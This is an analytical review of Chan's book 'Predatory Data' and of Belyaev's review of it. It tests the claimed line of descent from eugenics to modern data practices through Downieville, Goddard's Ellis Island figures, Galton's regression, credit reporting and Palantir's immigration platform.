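A year after the panel, Mother Jones described a group that does link fear of AI with the improvement of heredity. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation that Thiel had helped fund, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to argue for editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes some of the resulting children will be intelligent enough to keep AGI from destroying humanity. He thinks there is time because he puts the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at about 20 per cent.

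Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, the founders of Bootstrap Bio, argued in 2023 that only a "very limited number of people" had the intellect to protect the world from dangerous AI. Their company has since closed for lack of money. Other firms sell a milder service, screening embryos during fertility treatment. Thiel's Founders Fund led an early investment in one of them, Nucleus, which offers IQ predictions. The likely benefit is small, as Mother Jones cites a 2019 article in *Cell* that estimated an average gain of 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos.

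Defenders of these methods say that the old eugenics was a crime of the state, whereas today's parents choose for themselves. That difference is important, especially given the history of sterilisation laws, but it does not settle whether the word "eugenics" applies to these methods, because eugenicists also encouraged favoured people to have more children. Jonathan Anomaly, who speaks for the screening company Herasight, worried in his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" that people with higher IQs were having too few children.

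Benson-Tilsen's plan comes close to what Chan means by techno-eugenics, since it makes everyone's survival depend on a small number of exceptionally intelligent people. It is also good evidence for Torres's claim that transhumanism and fear of AI can coexist. But it involves only a few founders and their backers, and most proposals for controlling AI, including Yudkowsky's pause, do not depend on genetics.

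AI-safety writers do not seem to have published a response to *Predatory Data*. They have argued with Gebru and Torres, who attack them by name, but may have thought that a history of immigration files and community surveys didn't need an answer. They could reasonably start with Chan's objection to prediction. A researcher who wants to control a powerful AI has to decide whose wishes it should follow, and Chan objects that people who build systems on the most probable answer have already decided in favour of the majority.

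## Scholarly assessment in 2026 and the line from eugenics to present technology

Dmitry Belyaev's review in the first 2026 issue of the *Russian Sociological Review* seems to be the only academic journal review of *Predatory Data* published by December 2026, though there may be others, especially in languages other than English. Journals often take a year or more to review a book. The book also went through peer review before publication, according to the free edition's page for Chan, but publishers normally keep those reports private.

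### Belyaev's review

Belyaev, a professor of philosophy at Lipetsk State Pedagogical University in Russia, calls the book bold and deep. He describes Chan's method as a critical genealogy, which traces present technology back to the ideas and practices behind it, here from machine learning to Victorian racial anthropology. He thinks this gives readers a complete picture of a problem they usually see in fragments. He also praises her sources, which range from early twentieth-century archives to recent journalism, and her bibliography, which prominently features women and scholars from the Global South.

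He praises the book most for its novelty. Sociologists had written a good deal about biased algorithms, but in his view nobody had connected them with scientific racism in such detail. Like Chan, he is inconsistent about how strong the connection is. He begins by saying that data practices "echo" eugenic ideas, but soon afterwards says that digital discrimination has its "roots" in scientific racism. By the end he is again describing a resemblance, saying that supposedly neutral data often serve the same purposes as eugenic registers.

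Belyaev has three reservations, and he immediately softens each one. One is that the narrative jumps so quickly between periods, from Victorian England to Silicon Valley, that the connection isn't always obvious. He thinks the subject justifies these jumps and that they only require attentive readers. The problem is more serious than he allows, because a historian who claims that present technology descends from eugenics has to account for the years in between.

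Belyaev also discusses how widely Chan applies the idea of eugenics, from biometric surveillance to antisocial remarks by technology billionaires. He imagines a conservative critic accusing her of stretching the term too far, though no actual critic seems to have made this objection to the book in print. Belyaev rejects the objection, arguing that all Chan's examples share a wish to pick out and strengthen the "best" at the expense of the "superfluous", which he considers the core of eugenics.

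His remaining reservation is that Chan concentrates on English-speaking countries and mentions Latin America only occasionally. He would also like to know how predatory data works under undemocratic governments. Yet earlier in the review he describes her detailed account of Argentina, where activists created a national register of femicides (killings of women because they are women) and added victims missing from official reports to the state's figures. Latin America is therefore well represented in the book, but mainly as a place where people resist. Argentina is also a democracy, so this example leaves his question about undemocratic governments unanswered.

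The Soviet case bears on the claim of continuity between eugenics and present technology. The Soviet government shut down organised eugenics around 1930, and in 1932 it introduced internal passports that recorded each holder's nationality and social position. Soviet officials thus used records to sort people while rejecting eugenics, which suggests that a state can develop something like predatory data without eugenics.

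Neither Belyaev nor the trade reviewers tested the continuity claim against Chan's historical cases, so no critic has published the arguments below, about Downieville, Ellis Island and Galton's statistics, as objections to her book.

### The constable's ledger

According to Publishers Weekly's summary of Chan, the Chinese residents of Downieville, whom eugenicists had watched, were the earliest population monitored through data collection. Chan dates photographic records of Chinese women to the Page Act of 1875, so "earliest" may be the reviewer's simplification. The claim about eugenicists needs to be checked against the ledger.

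*The Dark Purpose Behind a Town Constable's Journal*, by the journalist Michael Luo, describes a small red book that belonged to John T. Mason, a town constable. Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history, excerpts the article. The book's first page is dated 8 April 1890, and the early entries include instructions for treating varicose veins and notes about a letter to a detective bureau in Cincinnati. A long index of names follows, with a note that D. D. Beatty photographed the Chinese at Downieville on 20 February 1894. The book contains 176 photographs, with each person's name, age, height, occupation and residence, and marks such as a crooked little finger or a mole under the ear.

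The details in Luo's list would help a policeman recognise somebody. A eugenicist would also have wanted to know about parents, children and inherited illnesses, which the list omits. The photographs may also have had a practical purpose, given their date. The Geary Act of 1892 required Chinese labourers to register and carry a certificate of residence. An amendment in November 1893 gave them six more months to register and added a photograph to the certificate. Beatty's session fell within those six months, so he probably took the pictures for the certificates, and Mason may have kept copies.

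Organised eugenics came later, with the American Breeders' Association's eugenics committee in 1906 and the Eugenics Record Office in 1910. San Francisco's mapping of its Chinese residents predates both. Belyaev, citing the book, reports that projects in the 1850s were meant to find threats to the city's "physical, moral and genetic health". These projects came before Galton's first argument of 1865. Nobody then used "genetic" in its modern sense, so the wording must be a later gloss.

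Chan could reply that here, as with the Page Act, she applies the word "eugenic" to older racial beliefs, which many white Californians held long before Galton had followers. That would support a claim of resemblance, but the order of events would still be a problem for any claim of descent. If officials were already photographing and indexing Chinese residents, eugenicists may have learned the practice from immigration control. The University of California Press traces present surveillance to both "anti-immigration and eugenics movements", and Downieville is much better evidence for the role of anti-immigration movements.

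### Goddard's figures

Henry Goddard's link to eugenics is not in doubt. He brought the Binet-Simon intelligence test to the United States in 1908, and Arizona State University's *Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957)* records that he came to advocate sterilising and segregating people with intellectual disabilities. The number that writers usually quote from his tests of immigrants is more problematic. In her commentary for Political Research Associates, Chan says he found "over 80 percent of non-Nordic immigrants" feebleminded. Belyaev, citing page 84 of the book, gives 80 per cent of new arrivals.

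Goddard published his results in September 1917, and The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) summarised them the same day. His staff had spent two and a half months at Ellis Island in 1913, testing people mostly through interpreters. Government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and Goddard's staff then removed the obviously intelligent. From the rest, they chose 152 people in four groups, and left eight young children out of the analysis.

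| Group | People chosen | Children left out | Classed as feebleminded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 35 | 5 | 83% |
| Hungarians | 22 | 0 | 80% |
| Italians | 50 | 2 | 79% |
| Russians | 45 | 1 | 87% |

The percentages for Hungarians, Italians and Russians come from a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*. The 83 per cent is 25 people out of 30. The Survey calls these 30 people Russians, but the numbers fit only the Jewish group, which had 35 members before Goddard left out five children.

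Chan's "over 80 percent" is therefore about right for the 144 people in the analysis. It can't be extended to immigrants in general, or even to immigrants from those four groups, because the staff had chosen people from the middle of the line. Goddard did not claim to have found the percentage for all arrivals at Ellis Island, but Belyaev's version omits that limit.

Goddard found the result hard to accept. He dropped the questions that fewer than three-quarters of the immigrants had passed and scored everyone again, which roughly halved the proportion to 40 per cent. He then decided that the new standard was too low for future American citizens. One of the dropped questions asked for definitions of common objects, and he was shocked that 60 per cent of the group had given a use instead, such as that a fork "is to eat with". A more careful psychologist would have wondered whether a tired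 traveller, speaking through an interpreter, had any reason to give a dictionary definition. Goddard maintained that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity".

In the 1917 paper *Mental Tests and the Immigrant*, Goddard asked whether immigrants' low scores came from heredity or deprivation, and he thought deprivation was more likely. If the defect were hereditary, he would have expected many inmates of institutions for the feebleminded to be of foreign parentage, but few were. If he was right, the immigrants' children would have ordinary intelligence. Even a committed eugenicist could thus produce data that didn't support a eugenic conclusion, though this didn't help the people officials had already sent back.

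Deportations for feeblemindedness had risen by about 350 per cent in 1913 and 570 per cent in 1914, compared with the previous five years. According to The Survey, the experiment had helped convince government doctors that the immigrants had low intelligence. Chan goes further in her commentary for Political Research Associates, claiming that Goddard's biased data helped bring race-based quotas into the immigration acts of 1917 and 1924. But Congress passed the 1917 act in February, seven months before Goddard published, and the act set no quotas. It imposed a literacy test and barred most immigration from Asia. An influence on the 1924 act is more plausible, since psychologists had by then tested more than a million soldiers and restrictionists cited the scores. Historians disagree about how much this mattered to Congress.

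Historians can trace one line of descent from person to person through intelligence testing. Goddard helped design the American army's tests in 1917. The psychologist Carl Brigham used the army's scores in a 1923 book that argued for the superiority of the "Nordic" race, and then led the development of the SAT, the college entrance test first given in 1926. Brigham disowned the book's conclusions in 1930, but the SAT continued. This history is strong evidence for Chan's account of merit and measurement, but it leads to college admissions, and further evidence would be needed to connect it to the companies that trade in personal data.

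### Galton's statistics

Belyaev thinks it no accident that the founder of eugenics also pioneered correlation and regression, because people first used such techniques to give social hierarchies a scientific justification. Galton did develop both methods while studying heredity. In a paper of 1886 he compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. Tall parents had children who were taller than average, but by less than the parents were. The relation was roughly:

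child's expected difference from the average = ⅔ × parents' difference from the average

If the parents' combined height was three inches above average, their children would be about two inches above average. Galton called this regression. The finding was awkward for him because he hoped to breed genius, and it meant that the children of exceptional parents would usually be less exceptional. Two years later he introduced correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. The researcher first rescales each quantity by its own spread, so that things measured in different units can be compared.

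Neither calculation depends on heredity. An agronomist can replace the parents with rainfall and the children with harvests, and the arithmetic is the same. Analysts now usually fit a regression line by least squares, a method that predates Galton's work. Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805 in a work on the orbits of comets. Anyone who condemns regression for its origins would have to explain why they count Galton's work but not Legendre's.

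Galton's use of regression does illustrate a danger in prediction. He used one generation to predict the next and assumed that the relation between them would hold. A bank that predicts repayment from the records of past borrowers makes a similar assumption. If earlier lenders gave Black customers worse terms, and more of them defaulted as a result, the effects of that treatment will lower later applicants' scores. This supports Chan's objection to systems that turn past patterns into future decisions, though the objection does not depend on who invented the method.

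### The "best" and the "superfluous"

Belyaev's reply to his imaginary critic works only if the motive he describes distinguishes eugenics from other kinds of selection. A medical school with a hundred places admits the applicants who do best in an exam, at the expense of everyone else. A life insurer charges smokers more, which keeps prices down for healthier customers. Both favour the "best" in some sense, but few people would call either eugenics. The school doesn't have to believe that ability is inherited, and the insurer isn't trying to decide who has children.

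A narrower test would require both a belief that human worth is inborn and an attempt to change the population by controlling who has children or who may enter. Compulsory sterilisation meets both conditions, as did the immigration policy Madison Grant wanted. Musk's posts about racial superiority bear only on the belief. The exam-monitoring software meets neither condition, although it treats students of colour unfairly. Another of the book's examples, which Belyaev places on page 194, also meets neither. In it, a Silicon Valley ideologue calls technology the engine of progress and warns that regulation will end in catastrophe. Belyaev compares this to Social Darwinism, but an economist with no opinion about heredity could make the same argument.

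The history of insurance shows why the narrower test is useful. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, argued that Black Americans died younger because of inherited racial traits, and insurers used his argument to justify refusing them cover. A historian can name both the person who brought hereditary race science into a commercial data business and the company that employed him. But Prudential had already reduced benefits for Black policyholders in 1881, so Hoffman supplied a theory for existing discrimination. Belyaev's broad definition would put Hoffman's work in the same category as a surcharge for smokers.

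### Other ancestors of commercial data

The data economy has other possible origins. The United States has taken a census every ten years since 1790, originally to apportion congressional seats and direct taxes among the states. For the 1890 census, Herman Hollerith built machines that tabulated the results from punched cards, and his company later became part of IBM. Credit reporting began as a business in New York in 1841, when Lewis Tappan founded the Mercantile Agency. Its correspondents across the country reported on merchants' debts, habits and character, and subscribers paid to consult the reports before lending. This is closer to the work of a modern data broker than anything Goddard did, and it began twenty-four years before Galton's first argument for eugenics. Tappan was a prominent abolitionist, so judging the industry by its founder would give too favorable a view of it.

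In her commentary for Political Research Associates, Chan describes ImmigrationOS, a platform that Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, is building for the American immigration agency ICE under a $30 million contract. It would combine tax, Social Security and immigration records into up-to-date profiles of people whom the agency might detain or deport. A system like this can have several origins. Chan's claim of descent from eugenics is strongest for the legal side, which has a fairly continuous history from Chinese exclusion through the 1924 act to the compulsory registration of foreigners in 1940. The practice of assembling scattered records into a profile of one person looks more like credit reporting.

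To show that eugenics also shaped the commercial side, a historian would need evidence such as a company buying a eugenics organisation's files or hiring its staff, early company manuals citing hereditary research, or company forms keeping categories that eugenicists had devised. Belyaev reports no such evidence from the book. Without it, the publisher's "direct line" from eugenics to big data as a whole remains a claim of resemblance, supported by some well-documented lines of descent in immigration law and testing.

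### The claim to be first

The University of California Press also calls *Predatory Data* the "first book" to draw that line. But Wendy Hui Kyong Chun directly connected eugenic methods to present prediction in *Discriminating Data*, which MIT Press published in 2021, four years earlier. In the chapter "Correlating Eugenics", she argues that correlation, on which much of big data's prediction depends, came out of eugenicists' attempts to breed a better future. Belyaev is more careful than the publisher, saying only that such a synthesis had been rare and that Chan's is the most detailed. Even so, his footnotes cite a 2024 article by Georgia van Toorn and Karen Soldatic on the "spectre of eugenics" in digital welfare.

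Chan covers much that Chun's chapter on correlation does not, including the photographs demanded of Chinese women, the tests at Ellis Island and the Argentine register. The publisher could more safely have claimed that Chan was the first to discuss this history of eugenic record-keeping alongside the work of people who collected data for other purposes, such as the residents of Hull House.
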